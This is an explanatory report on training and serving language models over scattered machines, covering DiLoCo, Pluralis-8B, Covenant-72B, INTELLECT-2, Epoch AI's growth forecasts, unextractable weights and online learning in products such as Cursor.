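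Using more nodes also lowers the quality of the trained model. Charles and colleagues measured this in a 2025 study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. By Epoch AI's reading of their results, going from one node to eight does as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and eight nodes are a poor guide to 10,000. But even a factor of two or three would cancel much of the benefit of free or cheap machines.

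### Splitting the model between nodes

Data parallelism excludes anyone whose machine can't hold and train the whole model. Pipeline parallelism lets people take part with a single graphics card, because each node trains only a few layers. But for each batch of text, the nodes have to send hidden states forward through all the stages and gradients back.

These messages are much larger than the ones in distributed inference because they carry every token of a text at once. The start-up Pluralis Research used its Agora system to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Each text had 4,096 tokens and each token's hidden state had 5,120 numbers, so one message at 32 bits per number would be 671 megabits. Sending it over a 200 Mbps connection would take more than three seconds, while a participant's node typically processed it in less than 0.3 seconds.

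The Pluralis team made the messages 100 times smaller by restricting what the model's layers can output. In a transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, each layer adds its result to the hidden state it received. Pluralis-8B's layers can add only combinations of the same 51 or so fixed patterns. A node therefore subtracts a part of the hidden state that the receiver already has, then sends only how much of each pattern is in the rest. Similarly, two numbers are enough to locate a point on a table once the table's position is known. The receiver can rebuild the hidden state exactly, but the restriction gives the model less freedom than an ordinary one of the same width. It has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted version would have about 12 billion.

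Wider models are easier to split this way. Doubling the number of values in the hidden state doubles the data a node sends but roughly quadruples its computing, so the node spends a smaller share of its time communicating. This helps with training larger models, although adding stages also adds trips across the network.

Agora combines the pipeline with data parallelism by keeping copies of each stage on several nodes. Programs that hold no weights send each text through one node per stage, giving more work to faster nodes and avoiding those that have failed. Every 20 steps, the nodes of a stage average 5 per cent of their weights in the background, so averaging all of them takes 400 steps.

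The copies differ slightly between averages, so each text has to return through the same nodes that handled it on the way forward. In a test with a model of about 1 billion parameters, returning texts through random nodes left the training loss (the average prediction error) about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps. In another test at this size, learning slowed markedly while fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected nodes completed the averaging, and it recovered once the faulty nodes were gone.

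Pipelines are less practical between institutions. Luo and colleagues first planned to put different layers at different universities, but firewalls made direct connections between the sites unreliable, so they chose their central server instead. They tested it by training two small models, GPT-2 Medium and Llama3-1B, across several universities. Covenant-72B's participants also avoided direct connections by uploading their updates to online storage for the others to download.

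BlockTrain is designed to remove the traffic between layers. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes how the start-up Spheroid Labs gives each block of layers its own training task. The block receives some text and a version of the correct continuation with random noise added, and learns to recover the original. Different blocks train on different amounts of noise. To produce text, the finished model starts from pure noise and passes it through the blocks in order, each removing some of the noise. No block needs a gradient from another during training, so nodes exchange updates only with others that train the same block.

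The evidence for BlockTrain so far comes from small experiments on Wikipedia text. With three blocks of four layers each, the loss reached 1.36 on a single graphics card, compared with about 1.32 for an ordinary transformer. When the team trained over the internet on three machines, the loss reached 1.81. Splitting the model into more blocks also raised the loss, from 2.20 with three blocks to 2.73 with twelve in short runs with 12 layers in total. This is a serious problem for a method meant for small machines, because the results get worse as each participant's share of the model shrinks. Toth and Oprisa also mention a BlockTrain model of 75.8 billion parameters, but they only ran a model of that size and did not train it.

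### What the main runs achieved

Apart from reinforcement learning, which Prime Intellect has distributed in INTELLECT-2, the runs that tell us most about training over the internet are these:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Machines | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes, with 112 H100s in total | Approved contributors |
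| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 nodes per round, normally with at least eight B200s each | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 contributors' nodes at a time, plus 44 run by Pluralis | Anyone who met the requirements, while there was room |

INTELLECT-1 showed that DiLoCo worked outside a laboratory, though the model was weak for its size. Covenant-72B is the best evidence that a large model trained over the internet can match centralised ones. Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on both and on three models that other developers had trained in data centres. K2 is a model with 65 billion parameters from the open-research project LLM360, and the other two are from Meta. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

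| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Llama 2 7B | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 41.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 45.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 70.3 | 76.2 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 63.3 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

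K2 is the fairest comparison for Covenant-72B because its training took only slightly more compute, about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule. Covenant-72B did better on two of these tests and worse on the other two. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B scored well above K2 on following instructions (64.7 against 45.5) but well below it on school mathematics problems (63.9 against 79.0).

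These results make it unlikely that training over the internet severely damaged the model, but they can't isolate the effect of the method because the models learned from different data. Covenant-72B finished pretraining on a selected mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a model that matches it isn't near the 2026 frontier.

A large model does not necessarily perform well. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that the start-up Nous Research is training with approved participants, scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU at the end of its first run. Random guessing gives about 25 per cent, because each question has four possible answers.

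Covenant-72B also wasted less time than INTELLECT-1. Its nodes computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, which kept the chips busy 94.5 per cent of the time. Lidin and colleagues say that this assumes upload speeds of no more than 110 Mbps. But at 146-fold compression an update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take nearly two and a half minutes to upload at that speed, so the participants probably had faster connections.

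At least 70 different participants contributed over the run, with an average of 16.9 contributing to each round after a validator had scored the submissions. Participation fell below what the team had planned, so they had to extend the training schedule partway through.

Joining the Covenant-72B training run took a small data centre's worth of equipment, though anyone who had it could take part. *DumpsterCluster* prices a B200 at $75,000, so eight of them cost $600,000. People could rent such machines instead of buying them, but the run still did not use ordinary people's computers.

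Pluralis-8B came closer to training on many people's machines. Avraham and colleagues let contributors join with a single graphics card, provided it had at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and 330 contributor nodes took part over 40 days. Of these, 55 per cent were gaming cards (the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090), 22 per cent were L40S data-centre cards, and the rest were workstation cards.

Most home computers would still have failed the entry requirements, which included 80 gigabytes of RAM, a 200 Mbps download speed and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. The median node had 504 gigabytes of memory, which suggests that many were servers, perhaps rented.

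The run was also limited to about 60 contributors at a time. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 got in at least once, usually after waiting several hours. Pluralis kept the first and last stages for its own nodes and placed four more of its nodes in each of the five middle stages. Only its nodes did the averaging, since an unreliable node in that role could have disrupted everyone else. If its machines in the middle stages were as powerful as those at the ends, outside contributors supplied about 44 per cent of the nominal computing power.

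The run kept processing about 170,000 tokens per second even though nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of its chips' advertised computing power, it processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a group of H100s in a data centre training a model of similar size. Bandwidth above the 200 Mbps minimum made no difference. Nodes with longer delays did less work, but they also tended to have different cards, so the delay may not be the only reason.

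Avraham and colleagues report the finished model's training loss but no benchmark scores, so its quality remains unclear. The loss ended at 2.41 after 60,000 steps. A centralised run covered only the first 27,000 steps, and its loss was slightly lower over that stretch. Because the centralised run used the same restricted layers and partial averaging, the comparison shows that using unreliable, scattered machines did little harm, but not how much harm the restrictions themselves did.

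### How large such runs could become

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pretraining runs had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less compute than the largest centralised runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. But decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest centralised runs were growing about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink about fourfold each year and, by Epoch AI's estimate, close in about five and a half years.

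Epoch AI doubted that this would happen, but bandwidth was not its main reason. Its estimate starts from INTELLECT-1, which reduced communication using only local steps and 8-bit numbers. Halving the bits and sending a quarter of the numbers would allow a model eight times larger over the same connections. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so this model would take 64 times as much computing to train. Overlapping communication with computing could double the model size again, which would quadruple the computing. Together, these changes would raise training compute from INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

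The harder problem is finding enough machines. Templar, the network on which participants trained Covenant-72B, was running at about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a leading data centre could achieve. Plenty of hardware exists elsewhere, since the largest single site held less than 2 per cent of the roughly 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. But most of those chips belong to companies that have their own uses for them, so Epoch AI looked at how much computing power other decentralised networks had gathered.

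Epoch AI puts the peak of Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Over 100 days, that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the total used to train GPT-4. A more cautious peak of 10¹⁸ would give about 9 × 10²⁴. Reaching either total would require volunteers to keep contributing at the peak rate for more than three months, and neither total is adjusted for the difference between protein simulation and model training.

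Bitcoin shows how much investment a decentralised network can attract when taking part is profitable. Its miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train models, however, and a training network would need a comparable source of income to attract similar investment.

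Epoch AI concluded from these two cases that decentralised runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold, and that the current rate of growth could last three to six years. But at the current rate of 20-fold per year, a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years, so growth would have to slow down sooner than Epoch AI suggests. This strengthens its main forecast that decentralised runs will not catch up with centralised ones this decade. Even a network as valuable as Bitcoin's would soon fall behind, because the largest centralised runs are growing fivefold per year, or 25-fold in two years.

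The two 2026 runs show little sign of 20-fold growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 and came about fifteen months later. That is roughly fivefold growth per year, no faster than the growth of centralised runs. Covenant-72B was already in progress when Epoch AI made its forecast, and its total lies within the forecast range. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and a single large project could change the growth rate. To keep up with 20-fold growth, though, a decentralised run would have to reach about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, more than 20 times Covenant-72B's total. Pluralis-8B used only about half as much computing as INTELLECT-1 had in 2024, but its contributors needed one graphics card each instead of a server full of H100s.

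## What participants gain from shared inference and from shared training

For people who want many others to benefit from AI, inference looks like a better place to start than training. The argument runs as follows:

1. Inference divides into independent jobs, which suits scattered machines.
2. Small machines can already do useful jobs.
3. Most people want to use a model, not make one.
4. Spreading inference therefore shares more of the benefit, and does so sooner.

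### How well the argument holds up

Different people's questions are independent, so they can be processed at different sites. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) also expects inference to be easier to spread across sites than training. But companies have a strong reason to batch questions together, because a chip that serves many users at once produces each token much more cheaply. A shared network therefore needs some advantage other than price, such as using hardware that people already own or letting users keep their questions on their own machines.

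Some training can be divided among machines nearly as well as inference. Kryś and colleagues expect reinforcement learning and other later stages of training to suit scattered machines particularly well, but there is little evidence so far. They note that INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained this way, seemed to do worse in later tests than the model it started from, though the scattering of the machines may not have been the cause.

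The claim about small machines is true for people with good gaming computers. A 24-gigabyte card can hold a model of about 30 billion parameters at 4 bits, and its owner can start asking the model questions on the day they download the weights. Someone with an ordinary laptop must use a much smaller model or rely on other people's machines. The same 24-gigabyte card also had enough memory for the Pluralis-8B training run, but the other entry requirements and the shortage of places kept most people out.

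More people almost certainly want to use models than to make them. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators for contributing machines to Pluralis-8B, a small number even for a run with limited places. But people who never want to train a model may still care how someone else trained it, since that affects which languages it handles well and what it refuses to do. Kryś and colleagues suggest that decentralised training could produce models that fit local conditions better, partly by using private data, such as conversations or records from cars, that the owners would not give to an AI company. People who serve someone else's model can influence these traits only by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data).

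So the conclusion is sound if "the benefit" means using a model, but it doesn't follow that shared inference also spreads ownership of models or the power to make decisions about them.

### Someone has to release the weights

The main objection to shared inference is that participants can run a model only if its developer has chosen to release the weights. Most of the models in the earlier examples came from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

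*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) argues that free releases of expensive models can't last. Publishing weights helps a company whose models are behind, because it attracts developers, but a large training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which the company eventually has to earn back. If Long is right, the companies most willing to publish weights are those that trail the leaders, and they may stop once they catch up. Shared inference would then usually give participants weaker models than the best closed ones.

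Long works for Pluralis Research, which is developing an alternative to open weights, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Companies have also kept publishing weights since he wrote the paper in December 2024, including Alibaba, which released its Qwen3 models in 2025.

Shared training could remove the dependence, since a group that trains its own model doesn't have to wait for a company to release one. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to matter more if the companies that usually release open weights stop doing so. For now it would be a poor substitute, because Covenant-72B, the strongest model that people have trained together over the internet, roughly matches one that Meta gave away in 2023. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because those companies can copy any useful new training method and run it on far more chips.

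### When better answers cost more computing

The value of having the weights also depends on how much computing a good answer takes. Developers used to improve their models mainly by training larger ones. Since OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, they have also improved results by letting a model reason at length before it answers. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in the computing used on a task can improve performance as much as a threefold to tenfold increase in pretraining, although the gains often level off after a few further tenfold increases.

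AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played much better with more computation per move, using the same weights. Its rating rose from 3,055, about the level of a professional player, when it chose moves without looking ahead, to 5,185 when it ran its network thousands of times per move to search through possible continuations. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s.

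If good answers come to need 100 times as much computing, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks. Someone who downloads or steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for all this computing, so the weights are worth less on their own. Developers also have less need for single huge sites, because they can spread inference over several smaller ones. Ord thinks smaller companies might find it easier to compete, since more of the total cost would come from serving each customer and less from training the model in advance.

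This supports distributed inference, but Ord is writing about data centres, and home machines could do only part of the work. If the extra computing goes into 100 separate attempts at a problem, 100 home machines can make one attempt each and a program can pick the best. That works well for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and Ord expects extra computing to help most. A single chain of 100,000 tokens can't be divided like this. One card generating 100 tokens per second would take about 17 minutes, while a model split across the internet, at the 3.8 tokens per second of the earlier example, would take more than seven hours.

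The same trend makes access less equal. Two people can download identical weights, but the one who can afford 100 times as much computing will get better answers to hard questions. Ord points out that OpenAI already charges ten times more for access to the version of its models that uses the most computing. Someone with a single card can make up for some of this by letting the model work on one important problem for a week, but can't do that for every question.

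Developers could also use the extra computing for training. They could let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in a similar way. Ord is unsure whether this will work for language models. If it does, the finished model will need little computing per answer, so the weights will be valuable again and shared inference will depend even more on whether developers release them.

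### Published weights and weights that nobody can take

If people who train a model together publish its weights, anyone can download, run and adapt the model. But a data centre can then serve it more cheaply than the network that trained it, and the income goes to the data centre. Long argues that this leaves people with too little reason to contribute.

He thinks payment could attract far more computing than goodwill. By his figures, the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 could in theory do about 300 times as much computing as Folding@home's volunteers did at their peak. But Bitcoin's miners, who are paid, drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times as much as Meta's chips would. Power is a misleading measure here, though, because AI chips cost much more per watt than mining machines. Epoch AI thought the same money could buy a one-gigawatt data centre, which would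 have only about four times the power of Meta's chips.

Long's proposal, Protocol Learning, splits the model among participants so that none of them can take a complete copy. Participants earn credentials in proportion to the computing they contribute. They can use these credentials to run the model on the network, or pass them on to others. Splitting alone doesn't protect the weights, because a participant could keep leaving and rejoining under new names until they had copied every part.

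*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this by continually changing the weights without changing what the model does. In a simple two-stage model, one node might multiply a number by 3 and the next might multiply the result by 2, so the model multiplies by 6.

- In one round, the nodes agree on a random number, 5. The first node multiplies its weight by 5 and the next divides its own by 5, giving 15 and 0.4. The product is still 6.
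- In a later round they do the same with 4, giving 60 and 0.1. The product is still 6.
- Someone who copied the first weight in the earlier round and the second weight in the later one has 15 × 0.1 = 1.5, which is useless.

In a real model, the random number is a large table of numbers. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the table has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. The nodes delete each table after using it, and newcomers have to wait two rounds so that they can't collect neighbouring pieces from consecutive rounds.

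An attacker therefore has to get a copy of every stage within three consecutive rounds. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of this as

T × (3pR)^S

where T is the number of rounds, p is the attacker's share of all nodes, R is the number of copies of each stage, and S is the number of stages. Suppose there are ten stages with ten copies each, and the network fills these 100 places at random from 10,000 nodes every 30 seconds for a year, which is about a million rounds. An attacker with 10 nodes has less than one chance in a billion. With 100 nodes, only 1 per cent of the total, the approximation breaks down and the exact formula gives about 76 per cent. The protection therefore depends heavily on keeping any one party's share small, or on leaving each node at the same stage, which Long and colleagues also recommend.

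Long and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with mismatched pieces of Llama 3.2 1B. The model assembled from these pieces was at first no better than one with random weights, and repairing it took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch. Changing the weights every 30 seconds slowed inference by about 3 per cent and took 10 per cent more memory. These results are promising, but they come from simulations on single machines with small models. An attacker who could get the same text through the network in two different rounds might work out the missing table with little effort. Long and colleagues consider this easy to prevent, but nobody has yet shown that on a live network.

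The two designs share different things:

| | Published weights | Unextractable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | Anyone with enough hardware, and customers of anyone who hosts it | People who hold credentials or buy access from the network |
| Who is paid | Whoever serves the model; those who trained it need another source of money | The participants who supplied computing |
| Who can leave with a copy | Anyone | No participant, if the protection works |

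Unextractable weights would stop a single company from withholding the model, but people who can't pay the network could still lack access. Ownership might not be widely spread either. Long notes that data-centre owners could join too, and if credentials are given out according to computing power, one company with thousands of chips would earn more than hundreds of people with gaming cards. People would also have little reason to pay the network for a model no better than those they can download for free.

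The organiser, Pluralis, may be another exception. Each contributor's node held only one stage of Pluralis-8B, but Pluralis ran nodes in all seven stages, and its nodes regularly saved the weights to online storage. The company could presumably have put the whole model together, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever had all the weights.

### A university with fifty graphics cards

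A university group with 50 RTX 4090s, each in its own computer, could serve an open-weight model such as Qwen3 8B to the university's 10,000 students and staff. If each person asks for 20 answers a day, at 1,000 tokens per answer, the cards have to produce 200 million tokens a day, or about 46 tokens per second per card. A card can do that while serving one request at a time. If a fifth of the requests arrive in the busiest hour, each card must produce about 220 tokens per second in that hour, which requires only small batches.

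The group would save very little money. Without batching, the electricity would cost about $16 a day at the earlier price of $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, and BeeNet would charge $16 for the same number of tokens. The group would gain control, because its questions would stay on campus, nobody could withdraw the model, and it could fine-tune the model on the university's own material. It could also split a larger model over the fast campus network, such as DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits, which fits in the memory of sixteen of the cards.

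Ord's analysis suggests that this would stop working if people came to expect 100 times as much reasoning per answer. The university would then need 20 billion tokens a day. Even if each card ran batches of 16 and produced 1,600 tokens per second, the cards together could produce only about 7 billion a day. The group would have to ration long answers or buy them from a data centre.

If the group wanted to join a training run instead, it could not join one like Covenant-72B. A run like Pluralis-8B could use its cards if the computers had enough RAM and the university could spare 10,000 Mbps of bandwidth, or 200 Mbps for each. The group would then fill 50 of the roughly 60 places for contributors.

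Pooling would make the training faster. Working alone at the efficiency that Pluralis-8B achieved, these cards would need about five and a half months to process its 500 billion tokens, compared with 40 days for the whole network. But the result would be a model about the same size as Qwen3 8B, trained on a quarter as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 2 7B in 2023. While the cards were training, the university would also have to get its 200,000 answers a day elsewhere, or 8 million over the 40 days.

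The design determines what the group gets in return. If the participants publish the weights, the group gets the same model as people who contributed nothing, so its reason to join is to help make sure the model exists. If the weights are unextractable, it gets credentials that may be worth something, but it can't run the model on its own cards or keep using it if the network closes. Lending 50 cards doesn't give it a say in the training in either case. Pluralis itself, for example, chose the model's design and the training text.

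Serving is therefore the better use of these cards while good open-weight models are available. Joining a training run would make more sense if the group worked in a language that those models handle badly and could influence the choice of data, or if companies stopped releasing new weights. The group could also do both, answering questions during the day and generating attempts for a reinforcement learning run at night. Generating attempts uses much the same software as serving and needs far less communication than pretraining.

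## How online learning changes the comparison

Running a model and training it have so far been separate jobs. Online learning combines them by using people's reactions to the model's answers to update its weights. Anyone who serves users then also collects training data, so the members of a network have to decide who gets to train on it.

### What counts as online learning

In online learning, a model's weights change in response to its own use while it stays in service, and later users get the changed weights. Several common features look similar to a user but leave the weights alone:

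| Method | What happens | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | More of the conversation stays in the model's input | Unchanged |
| Stored memory | Software saves notes about a user and adds them to later inputs | Unchanged |
| Retrieval | Software finds relevant documents and adds passages from them to the input | Unchanged |
| Periodic retraining | The developer collects data, trains and tests a new version, and releases it weeks or months later | Change only between releases |
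| Online learning | Use of the model supplies training data in a continuing loop | Change repeatedly during use |

*Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, explains that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, remembers users only by looking up earlier chats in a separate database. An operator can delete a harmful document or note from such a database, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026).

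The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. New training changes weights that the model's older abilities also depend on, so those abilities can suddenly disappear. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old material with the new. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small adapter beside them, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This works well for small adjustments but badly for large changes in skill. For a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the adapter might consist of two thin tables, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096. Their product is a correction to every weight in the full table, but they contain only 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

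The difference between online learning and periodic retraining is how often the model is updated. A developer who retrains a model every few hours on data from the previous few hours of use is doing online learning in batches, and the best-documented systems work this way.

### What deployed systems do in late 2026

Most large chatbots still have fixed weights between releases. By December 2025, no AI company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, according to law professor Wilf-Townsend's *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025). In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also thought continual learning at scale was some way off for the leading models.

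Narrower products got there first. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the company trains the model on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

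0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users quickly. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

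Other companies can buy tools for a similar loop. Datawizz (2026) announced one in January that treats a support worker's edits to a suggested reply as a sign of what the model should have written, and a reopened support ticket as a bad result. The announcement is a press release with no measurements, so it is evidence that a market exists but not that the tools produce better models.

Google Research is working on ways to reduce forgetting in models. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method, published in October 2026, that gives a model a scheduled "sleep" during which it takes no requests. Training first moves what the model learned in use into fresh weights, instead of overwriting old ones, and then continues on text the model generates. In one test, the model learned a series of new languages with almost no loss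 in the earlier ones. The method is still at the research stage.

### Learning from answers on scattered machines

In reinforcement learning on set problems, running a model already produces training data. The main example of doing this on other people's machines is INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained in 2025. Epoch AI counted more than 800 participating nodes. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) thank only 18 contributors by name in their paper, *INTELLECT-2*. That list may be incomplete, but many of the nodes probably had the same owners.

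The run started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that could already reason at length. Each round went as follows:

1. The company's own training machines sent the latest weights to the nodes through relay servers. This was 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbps.
2. The nodes wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems in mathematics and programming. They also scored the answers, by comparing them with a known solution or running the code, and gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
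3. Validators checked a random part of the work, usually within a minute.
4. The training machines compared each answer with the others to the same problem and changed the weights to make the better ones more likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The software discarded such groups and had the nodes generate more answers. This is one reason the nodes did about four times as much computing as the training machines.

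Training was asynchronous, meaning no machine waited for the others. In the longer of the two main experiments, the nodes needed about 29 minutes after each delivery to produce enough checked answers. Delivery took another 14 minutes, for a total of 43, while the training machines completed a step every 21 minutes. The answers therefore came from weights about two steps old. In an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers up to four steps old did no visible harm.

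A home connection would still have been too slow for this run. At 60 Mbps, a node would have needed 2.3 hours to download the weights. By then the training machines would have finished six more steps, and the relay servers, which kept only the last five versions, would have deleted the version it was downloading.

The run worked as a system, but the gains over the starting model were small:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
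|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the largest gain is less than one extra problem. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) acknowledges that large general improvements were hard to get from a model that had already been through so much reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 did worse than QwQ-32B in later tests, so even the small gains are doubtful. Although the run is good evidence that scattered machines can supply the answers, it only weakly supports the claim that a better model results.

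Prime Intellect trained its next model centrally. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 H200s, a data-centre chip. The model scored 90.8 on AIME 2024, but it started from a newer base model, so comparing it with INTELLECT-2 gives little evidence about central training. At 16 bits, its weights would take about 48 minutes to deliver at INTELLECT-2's speed and nearly eight hours at 60 Mbps. Even with central training, the company generated answers on inference nodes that ran as independent servers, and output rose in proportion to the number of nodes.

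### One owner, private copies or a shared model

In online learning, a model trains on real use instead of the set problems, and users' reactions replace the automatic scores. A network can organise this in three ways.

A central owner can learn from all its users, as Cursor does. Each conversation and the user's reaction to it are a few kilobytes of text, which take about a millisecond to send at 60 Mbps. If scattered machines serve the model, the owner also has to send them new weights, as in INTELLECT-2. But only the owner changes the weights, so there are never diverging versions to reconcile.

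Alternatively, each participant can train a private copy on their own use, so nothing has to cross the network. A 24-gigabyte card can train an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, but not all of the model's weights, because the weights and the gradient alone take up 32 gigabytes. The copies diverge from the first day, which doesn't matter if each owner only wants a model that suits them, but no one benefits from anyone else's corrections.

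In the third arrangement, participants train on their own use and regularly merge their updates into a shared model. This is federated learning, in which the data stay with their owners and only the updates travel. It brings back the synchronisation problem, and how serious that is depends on what the participants merge:

- An adapter with 40 million parameters at 16 bits is 640 million bits, which takes about 11 seconds to send at 60 Mbps.
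- All the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model are 128 billion bits, which take about 36 minutes.

Downloading the merged version takes as long as uploading an update at the same speed. On a 90-minute cycle like the fastest one for Cursor's Tab, exchanging adapters would take less than half a per cent of the time, and exchanging all the weights would take nearly 80 per cent. If the participants merged once a day, exchanging all the weights would take only 71 minutes of the day. These figures assume a server that collects and averages the updates. Without one, each of 100 participants might have to download the other 99 updates, which would take 18 minutes for adapters and 59 hours for full weights.

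An adapter's correction is the product of its two tables, so averaging the tables separately does not generally give the average correction. Suppose one participant's tables contain the single numbers 2 and 3, giving a correction of 6, and another's contain 4 and 1, giving 4. The average correction is 5, but averaging the tables separately gives 3 and 2, and a correction of 6. Participants can avoid this by fixing one of the two tables for everyone and training only the other, though this makes the adapters somewhat less flexible.

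Another problem is that participants want different things. If one participant's preference for long answers raises a weight by 0.04 and another's preference for short ones lowers it by 0.04, merging leaves that weight unchanged. DiLoCo's nodes also average their changes, but they all work towards the same goal. Merging is therefore more useful for corrections everyone would accept, such as the name of a new software function, than for matters of taste.

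### Whether the largest service learns the most

Online learning could favour whichever company already has the most users, because they produce the most feedback, which improves the model and attracts more users. Cheaper computing in large data centres strengthens this loop. So does control of the product, since a company that makes a code editor can see whether a programmer keeps or deletes the model's code. Someone who downloads open weights gets a fixed copy of the model, while the company's own version may change several times a day.

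User feedback is also noisy, so developers need a lot of it. Jackson and colleagues need large batches to see any progress. Suppose people accept a quarter of a model's answers, and a developer wants to know whether a new version has raised this by half a percentage point. For the difference to be twice its standard error, each version needs about 60,000 judged answers. The university from the earlier example, with 200,000 answers a day, could collect enough in a day if people judged most of them. Detecting an improvement a tenth as large takes 100 times as many answers, or 12 million for the two versions. The university would need two months to collect these even if people judged every answer, while a service with 400 million judged answers a day would need 43 minutes.

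The same calculation is somewhat encouraging for smaller networks. With a hundred times more feedback, a service can measure an improvement only ten times as precisely. A modest service can therefore achieve the first large improvements, and a larger one has an advantage mostly in the small improvements that follow.

Delays may do more harm here than they did for INTELLECT-2, whose answers had clear scores and could be a few steps old. Jackson and colleagues keep their data as fresh as possible because they think learning from an older version's answers would make a noisy signal even harder to use. The builders of a network that took a day to merge its updates would have to show that it could learn despite the delay.

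Published measurements of the benefit come mostly from Cursor. Its new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the old rate was 25 per cent, users accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 75. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, of which users would accept about 25 and reject 54. On these figures, feedback reduced unwanted suggestions far more than it increased useful ones. That is an improvement for programmers, but it doesn't suggest a large gain in the model's ability.

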